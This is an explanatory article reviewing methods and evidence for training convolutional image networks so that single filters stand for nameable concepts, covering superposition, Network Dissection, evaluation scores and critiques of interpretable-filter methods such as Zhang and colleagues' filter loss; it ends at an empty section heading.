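# Training convolutional networks so that single units stand for human concepts: methods and evidence

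## What it means for a unit to stand for a concept

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that recognises what is in a picture. It computes its answer through several layers of intermediate numbers, which have no labels. A doctor who wants to know why such a network flagged an X-ray would like to find one number inside it that stands for "bone spur", but usually there isn't one. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to train networks so that single units match concepts people can name. Whether they have succeeded depends on what "match" means, and it has several definitions, some much more demanding than others.

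### From pixels to a prediction

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. For example, a filter for an image with a single colour channel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over an evenly grey patch, the sum is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side to the right, and the grid of sums, called its feature map, shows where they occur. Most networks then set every negative number in the map to zero, an operation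 called ReLU.

A layer holds many filters. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the evidence below, has 256 in its fifth and last convolutional layer. From the second layer on, filters slide over the stack of feature maps from the previous layer instead of over pixels, so they can detect patterns made of simpler ones, progressing from textures to parts of objects to whole objects. The maps shrink through the network to between 7 and 14 positions per side. The final layers combine the last maps into one score per class, such as "kitchen" or "coast", and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

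Training starts with random weights. It repeatedly compares the network's prediction for each image with the correct class and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error depends only on the final scores, so it does not measure what a filter in the middle of the network detects.

A unit is one filter together with its feature map. At any one position in the image, the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produce 256 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in activation space, a space with one axis per unit. A concept may lie along one of these axes or along any other direction in the space, which corresponds to a weighted mix of units. A concept is axis-aligned when it lies along an axis, so that a single unit represents it.

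### Why one unit often responds to several things

A unit that has no single meaning is called polysemantic. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reprints a well-known example, a unit that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

For each of 1,189 labelled concepts, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the single AlexNet filter that best told whether an image contained the concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in the same layer. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of the concepts. When the task was to outline the concept in the image, it did at least as well for 75.7% of the 682 concepts they could test. Most of the exceptions in the yes-or-no task were concepts with 20 or fewer training examples, where a combination of many filters easily overfits. For most kinds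 of concept, performance on that task levelled off only at around 50 filters.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that some filters each served many concepts. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were the best available filter for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task and at least 30 in the yes-or-no task. An even split would have given each filter 10.7 and 18.6 concepts respectively, so these counts are less extreme than they sound. Part of the explanation, as they point out, is that a layer has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so concepts have to share filters.

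The extreme form of sharing is called superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units by using directions that overlap. A "feature" here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

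*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example of how two features can share one number. One feature is stored as +1 and the other as −1, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. Recovery fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently in 5% of images, this happens in only 0.25% of them.

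Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each align with one unit. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, but the features stay at right angles to each other, and rotating the axes back restores the original exactly. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real trained networks comes from superposition and how much from rotation. The difference matters for training meant to remove polysemantic units. Training could undo a rotation without losing any features, but in a layer with more features than units, a concept can have its own unit only if the layer gives up another feature or grows wider.

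ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes of a convolutional network different from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with single units, but they stress that it does not guarantee this.

The usual remedy for polysemantic units leaves the network unchanged. A second, smaller model, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the trained network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. It must then reconstruct the activations from that list. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the hope that each feature will respond to one concept. However, Shi and colleagues report that on several standard evaluations, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones.

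### Network Dissection

Claiming that a unit matches a concept requires a way to check. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a procedure for this in *Network Dissection*, and most later work on convolutional networks builds on it. They assembled a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most of these, people had marked the concept pixel by pixel, so the labels show where a cat's leg is in an image as well as whether there is one. Textures and scenes are labelled only for the whole image.

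The procedure then runs every image through the network. For each unit, it finds the response level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges each of the unit's feature maps to the size of the image and marks the area where the response is above that level. This gives a rough outline of whatever the unit responds to most strongly. Finally, the procedure compares the outline with the area that people labelled for each concept.

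The score for the comparison is the intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them, with both areas summed over the data set. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example that uses whole images instead of pixels. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on the first three. The label "pet" scores 3/3, or 1. The label "dog" scores 2/3, because the unit is also active on the cat. The label "animal" scores 3/6, because the unit is inactive on the other three animals. IoU therefore drops when a label is either too narrow or too broad for the unit.

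Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold. If the unit's region and the labelled region are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of each region's area. Some leniency is reasonable because the feature maps are coarse and the cut-off leaves each unit only half a percent of the positions. Bau and colleagues also found that other thresholds did not change which networks scored higher. If a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, only the one with the highest IoU counts. A layer's final score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, which they call unique detectors.

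To test the automatic labels, human raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they judged the automatic label a fair description 71% of the time, compared with 91% for descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% for automatic labels and 82% for human descriptions.

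A "detector" in this sense is a unit whose strongest responses fall on a concept more than trivially often. The unit doesn't have to respond every time the concept appears, and Fong and Vedaldi found that on many images that plainly contain a dog or a train, the best single filter for the concept never crossed its threshold. The count also keeps only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responds to both airplanes and dining tables can count as an airplane detector.

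### Rotating the axes

Even a generous test can settle whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. An earlier study found the two equally interpretable. If so, nearly every direction in the network's representation matches some concept, and finding a unit that matches one doesn't show that the unit is special. The alternative is that training tends to align single units with concepts.

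Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if any direction were as good as any other. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle.

The rotation destroyed no information. Let f(x) be the layer's output on an image x, g the rest of the network and Q the rotation, so that the rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x). A network that computes g(Q⁻¹r) undoes the rotation and gives exactly the same predictions as the original. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations in practice, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account from largely the same group. They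 froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, then reset and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated axes.

Axis alignment is separate from accuracy, since two networks that classify equally well can differ greatly in how many of their units match a concept. Training on class labels produces a fair amount of axis alignment, presumably with help from ReLU.

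Ordinary engineering choices also affect how many units detect concepts. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales each unit's responses, the number of detectors dropped markedly while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They guessed, but did not test, that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. In a slightly modified AlexNet, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units gave many more concepts a detector at similar accuracy, as one would expect if the narrower layer was crowded. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

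### A stricter definition, and a score that can miss the point

Rudin and colleagues ask for much more than an overlap above 0.04. In their definition a layer is disentangled with respect to a concept c if one unit carries everything that the layer holds about it:

Signal(c, unit) = Signal(c, layer)

When a unit stands for the concept "lamp", information about lamps reaches the prediction only through that unit. In a fully disentangled layer, this holds for every unit and its concept. Rudin and colleagues add that training each unit to classify its own concept well isn't enough. The lamp unit may recognise lamps perfectly while the bed unit's activation is still correlated with the lamp unit's.

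The definition does not specify how to measure "signal", and taken literally it seems too strict for concepts that occur together. Because lamps are common in bedrooms, a unit that detected only beds, with perfect accuracy, would still allow a better-than-chance guess about lamps. A workable definition has to allow for such correlations. Shi and colleagues distinguish between being able to read a concept from a layer and showing that the network relies on it. Showing reliance requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes too.

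Much of the work on concept units reports another measure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a unit scores a randomly chosen image with the concept higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. Suppose a unit gives two striped images 0.9 and 0.4, and two plain images 0.6 and 0.1. The striped image scores higher in three of the four possible striped-plain pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

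AUC needs no threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether a unit responds *only* to its concept. For example, in a set of 1,000 images, a unit might be equally active on 10 images of airplanes and 10 of dining tables, and silent on the other 980. Half of the images that activate it are not of airplanes. Its AUC for airplanes is still 985/990, or about 0.995, because each airplane image ranks above the 980 silent images and ties with the 10 table images. Its IoU, counting whole images, is 10/20, or 0.5.

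Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness more generally. They took units with known concepts and corrupted the labels, either by deleting half of the positive labels at random or by adding an equal number of false positives to the original ones, then checked whether each of 18 scores fell as it should. Five scores, including IoU, reliably passed both checks. AUC failed one of the checks whether they used the unit to predict the label or the label to predict the unit. It failed because when a concept occurs in few images, the many irrelevant images outweigh the errors. Most concepts are rare, so a high AUC is weaker evidence than it appears that a unit stands for its concept.

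### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible, in general, to find the natural axes of the data without labels for concepts. Their setting differs a little from image classification. They suppose that a few independent factors, such as the size and brightness of a square, generate each image. The learner sees the images but never the factors, and should end up with one coordinate for size and one for brightness.

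The theorem is that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors together have exactly the same probability distribution as the old. The proof first replaces each square's size with its percentile among all sizes, and then with the value at that percentile on a standard bell curve. It does the same for brightness. Plotted against each other, the two transformed factors form a round cloud of points. Because the cloud is round, rotating it by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new coordinate mixes size and brightness. The proof then reverses the first steps to return to the original scales. The two resulting factors are independent and have the right distributions, but each is a blend of size and brightness.

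For each such scrambling, another generator can start from the blended factors, unscramble them and draw the same square as before. Both generators produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a learner trained only on images cannot determine which one produced them. If it learns the factors of one generator, they will be entangled with respect to the factors of the other.

A learner can overcome this problem with an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that its designer builds in. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model needs a bias so that training picks out a particular set of solutions, and that this bias must fit the data so that those solutions are the true factors. Existing methods had biases that might in principle have been good ones, so the team tested them by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets of simple,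 mostly artificial images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good models without labels for the factors.

The theorem does not strictly cover networks trained on class labels, because labels add information beyond the images, but the rotation experiment largely extends its conclusion to them. If a layer is rotated and the next layer undoes the rotation, the final prediction stays the same, and so does any error that depends only on that prediction. Class labels alone therefore don't favor a layer whose axes align with concepts over a rotated copy. Any alignment must come from something else, such as the effect of ReLU on individual units.

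That leaves two things a designer can add. One is supervision, which combines labels for the concepts in each image with a training procedure that ties each concept to a unit. Concept whitening rotates a layer until its axes fit labelled examples, while concept bottlenecks make every prediction pass through units trained on concept labels. Labels remove the ambiguity in the theorem, but only for the labelled concepts. Even then, a unit can match its label and still carry information about its neighbours, as the lamp and bed units do.

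The other is structure, a bias in the architecture or the training error that favours some axes over others. A designer might, for example, penalise a filter whose responses scatter across the image instead of gathering in one place. This approach needs few or no concept labels. A preference for compact responses can force training towards one particular set of axes, but the designer doesn't control whether those axes correspond to anything a person would call a wing or a beak, because that depends on the images.

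## Training each filter to detect one object part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter near the top of a network to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. They gave the network class labels but no part labels. They reasoned that a part appears in one place on an object, while a pattern that recurs all over it is probably a texture. So they trained each filter to respond in one place per image, and only in images of one class. Taken strictly, this means that a cat's left and right eyes need separate filters.

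The method adds a mask and a filter loss. The mask removes a filter's responses far from its strongest one, both during training and afterwards. The filter loss is an extra term in the training error that penalises filters whose responses have the wrong shape. Most of the doubts about the results arise because the effects of the mask and the loss are hard to separate.

### Templates and masks

Take one filter whose feature map, after ReLU, is a grid of n by n responses. For each of the n² positions there is a template, a grid of weights that describes the ideal feature map for a part at that position. If μ is the position, the weight at a point d steps away (counting horizontal and vertical steps) is

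t = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

The constant τ only sets the scale, and β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 4, determines how fast the weights decrease with distance from μ. The weight is highest at μ, turns negative further out and never drops below −τ. An extra negative template has the weight −τ everywhere. A feature map fits this template best when the filter doesn't respond at all, which is how the filter should behave when the part is absent.

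To see how well a feature map fits a template, multiply each response by the weight at the same position and add up the products. Suppose a filter with a 3-by-3 map responds with 6 to a cat's head in the centre, with 3 to the ears just above it and with 2 to a paw in the bottom right corner. In multiples of τ, the template for the central position has a weight of 1 in the centre, 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 one step away, and −1 in the corners:

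```
feature map      template for centre      products
0   3   0         -1   -1/3   -1          0  -1   0
0   6   0        -1/3    1   -1/3         0   6   0
0   0   2         -1   -1/3   -1          0   0  -2
```

The products for the central template add up to 3. The same map scores −1 on the template for the top middle position, −7 on the one for the bottom right corner and −11 on the negative template, so the central template fits best. Without the response to the paw, the map would score 5 on the central template.

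The mask uses the same templates. For every image, the network finds the filter's strongest response, takes the template for that position, multiplies each response by its weight and replaces negative results with zero. In the example, only the 6 in the centre remains. Real feature maps are larger, and the mask keeps more positions. In VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, the top maps measure 14 by 14. The weights stay positive up to three steps from the peak, so the next layer receives responses only from a diamond of 25 positions out of 196. The network applies such a mask even to images that don't contain the part, because it has no labels at test time to identify those images.

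### The filter loss

The loss depends on how clearly each feature map matches one template and no other. Zhang and colleagues turn the fit into a probability:

p(x|T) = exp(fit(x, T)) / Z_T

Here x is a feature map, T is a template, and Z_T is the sum of the same exponential over all training images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With their settings, all n² + 1 templates are equally likely before anyone looks at the image. The loss is the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates:

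Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

where p(x) is the average of p(x|T) over the templates. A map that is equally probable under every template contributes log 1 = 0. A map that is much more probable under one template than under the others makes the mutual information larger and the loss smaller.

This loss splits into three terms, each an entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the answer is certain and log k when k answers are equally likely. The first term, the entropy of the templates before any image is seen, stays constant during training. The second is the uncertainty, given the feature map, about whether the image belongs to the filter's class, that is, whether the map fits one of the positive templates or the negative one. It is low if the filter responds to a single class. The third is the uncertainty about where the part is, assuming it is present. It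 is log 2, or about 0.69, when two positions are equally good candidates, and close to 0 when the map has a single sharp peak.

Training uses the class labels when it computes how to adjust the weights. It assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. For an image of that class, the target is the template for the position of the filter's strongest response, so training strengthens responses near that position and weakens those further away. For images of other classes, the target is the negative template, and training weakens all the filter's responses.

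None of these terms specifies which part a filter should detect or requires it to detect the same part in every image. The third term is computed separately for each image. It penalises a filter that responds to both heads and paws when both are in view, as they are in most photographs of whole animals. But a filter that responded to faces in front views and to tails in rear views would satisfy it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether each filter keeps to one part.

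### Results on animal parts

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three networks of the VGG family. In each network, they applied the method to the filters of the top convolutional layer and of a new layer added above it. The lower layers started from weights trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Pascal VOC Part, one of their three data sets, has outlines of the parts of six kinds of animal. In the single-category task, a network only had to distinguish cropped images of one kind of animal from images of other categories.

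Their first score, part interpretability, applies Network Dissection to one image at a time. A filter matches a labelled part in an image if the IoU exceeds 0.2, five times the threshold that Bau and colleagues used. For each filter, they find the part it matches in the largest share of images, and that share is the filter's score. The layer's score is the average over its filters.

The second score, location instability, uses only the position of the filter's strongest response. If a filter always detects the shoulder, the distance from that position to the head should be about the same in every image. The score is the standard deviation of that distance, measured as a fraction of the image's diagonal and averaged over several landmarks and all filters. Lower scores are better. The table gives the results for single-category networks on Pascal VOC Part, with the ordinary network first and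 the modified one second.

| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

The average AlexNet filter matched its best part in 65% of the images that show the part, up from 35%. VGG-S gained much less, and its score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Location scores improved by similar amounts in all four networks. In an image 224 pixels square, AlexNet's scores correspond to a spread that fell from about 44 pixels to 28. For comparison, neighbouring positions on a 14-by-14 feature map are 16 pixels apart. The gains in location score were as large or larger on the other two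 data sets. On CUB-200-2011, which has 11,800 photographs of birds, AlexNet's score improved from 0.150 to 0.070.

Like Network Dissection, part interpretability counts only a filter's best match, so it is a weaker test than its name suggests. The parts are also coarse; a bird's "torso", for example, includes the neck and wings. A filter that outlined the entire bird would match the torso in every image where the torso made up more than a fifth of the outline, and would get a perfect score without singling out any part. Location instability doesn't have this problem, but because the animals are cropped, their heads and torsos tend to be in similar places, so even a filter that always peaked in the middle of the image might look fairly stable.

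The modified networks were less accurate in the single-category task, where VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. They were more accurate when they had to tell all six animals apart. With the usual softmax loss, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters whose meaning becomes clear early in training make the rest of the learning easier. However, the modified networks also had one more convolutional layer, and the accuracy comparison doesn't control for it.

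### How much of this is the mask?

The part-interpretability score takes its region from the feature map after masking. The mask leaves one compact patch of activity per image, which is much more likely to overlap well with a head than scattered activity is. The masked map does reflect what the network uses, since the next layer receives only that map. But comparing the score with that of an ordinary, unmasked network can't show that training changed what the filter itself detects.

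A longer journal version supplies some of the missing comparisons. In it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, also trained networks with an extra ordinary layer, and networks with the mask but without the filter loss. These are the location-instability scores on Pascal VOC Part:

| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
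|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Nearly all of the improvement occurs without the filter loss, and VGG-16 does slightly better without it. The mutual information, the negative template and the two entropies therefore contribute almost nothing to this result.

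The filter loss does reduce instability in the first of VGG-16's two modified layers. Instability there was 0.139 in an ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask only and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. On a data set of 30 kinds of animal, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. The loss contributes more than the mask in this layer, but the total improvement is much smaller than in the second.

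The clearest evidence that the filter loss works comes from feature maps before masking. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of total activity inside the area that the mask would keep. The loss raised this share from 37% to 57% in VGG-16 and from 22% to 41% in VGG-S, so it does train filters to respond more compactly. But 43% of the activity in VGG-16 and 59% in VGG-S still fell outside that area, so much of the tidiness of the published maps comes from the mask deleting it.

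The journal version repeats the part-interpretability scores without a mask-only comparison, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the rise from 0.348 to 0.654 comes from training and how much from masking the maps before scoring them.

On Pascal VOC Part, the mask alone lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 95.40% to 93.98%, and adding the filter loss hardly changed it. In VGG-16, the mask and the loss each lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. In VGG-M, the mask alone lowered accuracy to 93.13%, and adding the loss raised it to 94.17%.

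### One filter, one class, one place

The filter loss should also make each filter respond to a single class. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the filters' average peak response to images of their own class and of other classes. In a VGG-16 trained with the logistic loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, adding the filter loss raised the response to the filter's own class from 40.5 to 948.9 and the response to other classes from 12.9 to 81.5. The filters became more selective, as the ratio between the two responses rose from about 3 to 1 to almost 12 to 1, but they still responded to other classes, which the negative template is meant to prevent.

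The form of the loss may explain these huge numbers. In the 3-by-3 example, the central template scored 3 and the negative template −11, a difference of 14. With τ at 0.5/9, the map is about 2.2 times as probable under the central template as under the negative one, ignoring the Z constants. If every response were ten times as strong, the ratio would be about 2,400. A filter can therefore lower its loss by responding more strongly, without becoming more selective.

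In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a single filter could predict an image's class. They classified an image as a bird whenever the filter's peak response exceeded the best possible threshold. Averaged over filters, accuracy was 72.1% in an ordinary VGG-16 and 82.4% in the modified one. Individual filters in the modified network therefore carry more information about whether an image shows a bird, but the test doesn't establish that they do so by detecting a part such as a wing or a beak.

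The team examined the filters and labeled each one with the name of a part. In the network for cats, 56% of the filters detected eyes and 33% the nose and mouth. In the network for horses, 75% detected the torso. The loss treats each filter separately, so it does not discourage dozens of filters from detecting the same part while other parts go undetected. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many of the learned parts, such as an area covering the head and neck, have no everyday name.

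Some assumptions limit where the method can work. Each image must contain a single object, since two cats would produce two peaks. Classes must not share parts, an assumption the journal version defends by arguing that the eyes of dogs and cats look different in context. Each filter serves only one class, so many classes require many filters. The top layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, so about half of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet task would have none. The experiments used at most 30 classes.

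Both versions leave out residual networks, which were already a standard design in 2017. Skip connections in these networks add a layer's input to its output, so a single feature map mixes patterns from several filters. Zhang and colleagues excluded residual networks to keep the evaluation simple. They also found that the modified networks were a little easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. For VGG-M, the average change needed fell from 0.0030 to 0.0024, though it varied widely between images. They attribute this vulnerability to the networks' neglect of texture.

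### Groups of filters for parts and regions

A diamond-shaped template suits a head better than it suits a region such as the sky behind a bird. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues dropped the templates and the mask to allow parts and regions of any shape. The team includes Quanshi Zhang, the first author of the original method. Building on Fong and Vedaldi's finding that networks usually spread a concept over several filters, they trained groups of filters to respond to the same part or region.

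The similarity between two filters is the correlation between their feature maps across images, plus 1. It is 2 for filters that vary identically, 1 for uncorrelated filters and 0 for exact opposites. Each group of filters has a ratio, which is the total similarity among its own filters divided by the total similarity between those filters and all filters in the layer. The loss is minus the sum of these ratios.

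For example, suppose a layer has four filters in two groups of two. Filters in the same group have a similarity of 1.8, and filters in different groups are unrelated, which gives them a similarity of 1. Counting each filter's similarity of 2 with itself, a group's internal total is 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The four pairings with the other group add 4, so the ratio is 7.6/11.6, or 0.66. If all four filters were identical, the ratio would be 8/16, or 0.5. The loss favours groups whose filters are similar to each other and different from those in other groups, which the original method did not encourage.

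After each pass through the training images, a standard clustering method regroups the filters to minimise the same loss, and training continues with the new groups. The number of groups is fixed at 5 for most of the data sets and 16 for a large collection of faces. When there are several classes, a further term in the loss encourages images of the same class to activate the same groups.

This loss rewards filters for responding alike, but filters that respond alike may each detect more than one part. Two filters that both responded to heads and to paws, in the same proportions, would be perfectly correlated. Shen and colleagues say that the filters in a group verify one another, but they could also all respond to the same mixture of parts.

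To test the filters, the team measured how each filter's active region divides among labelled areas such as head, torso, legs and background. Their inconsistency score is the entropy of these shares. A filter active only on the head scores 0, and one that divides evenly between head and torso scores 0.69. A second score, diversity, is the share of the image's pixels that at least a fifth of the filters cover. A network could get a good inconsistency score if every filter responded to the same tiny spot, so Shen and colleagues compared networks at equal diversity.

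At equal diversity, the compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and those with the original filter loss. The ordinary networks scored barely better than feature maps shuffled at random between images. This is surprising, because Network Dissection finds dozens of detectors in ordinary networks. Part of the reason may be that the new score uses only three to five large areas per object, so a filter that reliably detects fur on both head and torso counts as inconsistent.

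Shen and colleagues also tried the original filter loss on newer designs, including the residual network ResNet-18. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three rows are for the single-category task on Pascal VOC Part, and the last is for telling six animals apart.

| Network | Ordinary | Original filter loss | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
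| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |
| VGG-16, six animals | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |

The original loss raised the error rate of ResNet-18 from 2.2% to 6.7%. The compositional version reduced accuracy less in the single-category task, usually by under one percentage point, although VGG-16 lost 1.5 points. In the six-animal task, the compositional VGG-16 was the least accurate of the three versions.

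### Concept groups

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) object to the mask for a different reason. They argue that deleting responses can reduce what a network can represent, and that a penalty during training is gentler. Their method also divides filters into groups, but it fixes the groups before training and covers every convolutional layer. Apart from the ordinary classification error, its losses use no labels, not even class labels.

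The method first converts each filter's responses into numbers between 0 and 1, which form a soft outline of the area where the filter is active. Three additions to training then shape these outlines and the weights that produce them.

The group activation loss makes the filters in a group respond in the same areas. For two soft outlines a and b, it uses the distance

D(a, b) = 2‖a − b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖ + ‖a − b‖)

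where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values over all positions. If the outlines contain only zeros and ones, this is exactly 1 minus the IoU. For example, if one filter is active at positions 1 and 2 and another at positions 2 and 3, they share one position out of three. The formula gives 2·2/(2 + 2 + 2) = 2/3, which is 1 − 1/3.

For each filter separately, the spatial loss finds the centre of the filter's outline and penalises activity in proportion to its distance from that centre. Its effect resembles that of the diamond templates, but it doesn't delete any activity or limit the size of the active area.

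The third addition, the block norm, replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. It takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each group, then adds up the results. This tends to shrink entire groups towards zero while leaving others strong, so that the network doesn't use several groups for the same concept, such as "car". Varshneya and colleagues also tried to tie each group to the corresponding group in the next layer, but dropped the idea because the filters stopped responding.

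A first test used artificial images with two figures, each a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green. The three shapes, three colours and nine combinations make 15 concepts. The only label indicated whether the image contained a square. With ordinary weight decay, the second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 concepts. With all three additions, it had detectors for 14, including several that were not obviously useful for predicting the label.

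They then used Bau and colleagues' procedure to count unique detectors in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, and on ImageNet. The totals here are for all the convolutional layers tested.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Block norm only | All three additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation, Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 |
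| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 315 | not reported | 332 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | not reported | 266 |

The gain was large for AlexNet on Places365, but 43 of the 55 additional detectors came from the block norm alone, which penalises weights regardless of where filters respond. On ImageNet the gains were slight, and in the last layer of VGG-16 the number of detectors fell from 89 to 83. Varshneya and colleagues trained their own networks from scratch but compared them with ordinary pretrained networks from public collections, so differences in training could easily account for a gain of five or seven detectors.

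Filters that duplicate one another add nothing to the unique-detector count, so the increase is to the method's credit. But the count does not penalize filters that also respond to other concepts, so it only partly tests whether each filter detects a single part.

Varshneya and colleagues report that AlexNet's accuracy on Places365 fell from 51.14% to 50.46%, while VGG-16's stayed at 54.91%. On ImageNet, both networks lost 1.2 percentage points, although they state that accuracy fell by less than 1% in each case.

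### Later tests

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) both describe the filter loss and its compositional successor as standard examples of interpretable filters. However, as of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the measurements of part interpretability or location instability, or the detector counts of concept groups. The test on ResNet-18 came from a team that included the method's inventor, and it measured accuracy and overlap with large areas, not the original scores.

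Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation*, addressed the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that appears in all these results. They disturb the background of each training image, check whether the network still bases its answer on the same area, and give more weight to images where it doesn't. They report higher accuracy and more precise localisation for both ordinary and interpretable networks. But this doesn't establish what single filters detect, because a network can use the right area even when its individual filters each respond to several parts.

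The closest thing to an outside test of the compositional network is in *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a rival method that assigns filters to classes. The paper comes from Tongji University in Shanghai, where most of the compositional network's inventors also worked. *PICNN* measures how much each filter's activity reveals about the image's class, using the class it reveals most about. The compositional version of ResNet-18 scored lower than an ordinary ResNet-18 on all three data sets tested: 0.067 against 0.191 on CIFAR-10 and 0.052 against 0.148 on STL-10, both sets of photographs in ten classes, and 0.140 against 0.203 on Pascal VOC Part. Its accuracy was about the same on CIFAR-10 and between two and three percentage points lower on the other two.

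A filter that detects sky or legs should carry little information about the class, so a low score here doesn't prove that the filters fail to match parts and regions. It does suggest that individual filters carry less information about the class when they are trained to behave alike within groups. Guo and colleagues also raise the practical objection that even when a filter detects a single part, training doesn't reveal which one, so someone still has to compare the filter with labelled images, using a tool such as Network Dissection, to find out.

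## Reserving filters for single classes, and what this costs

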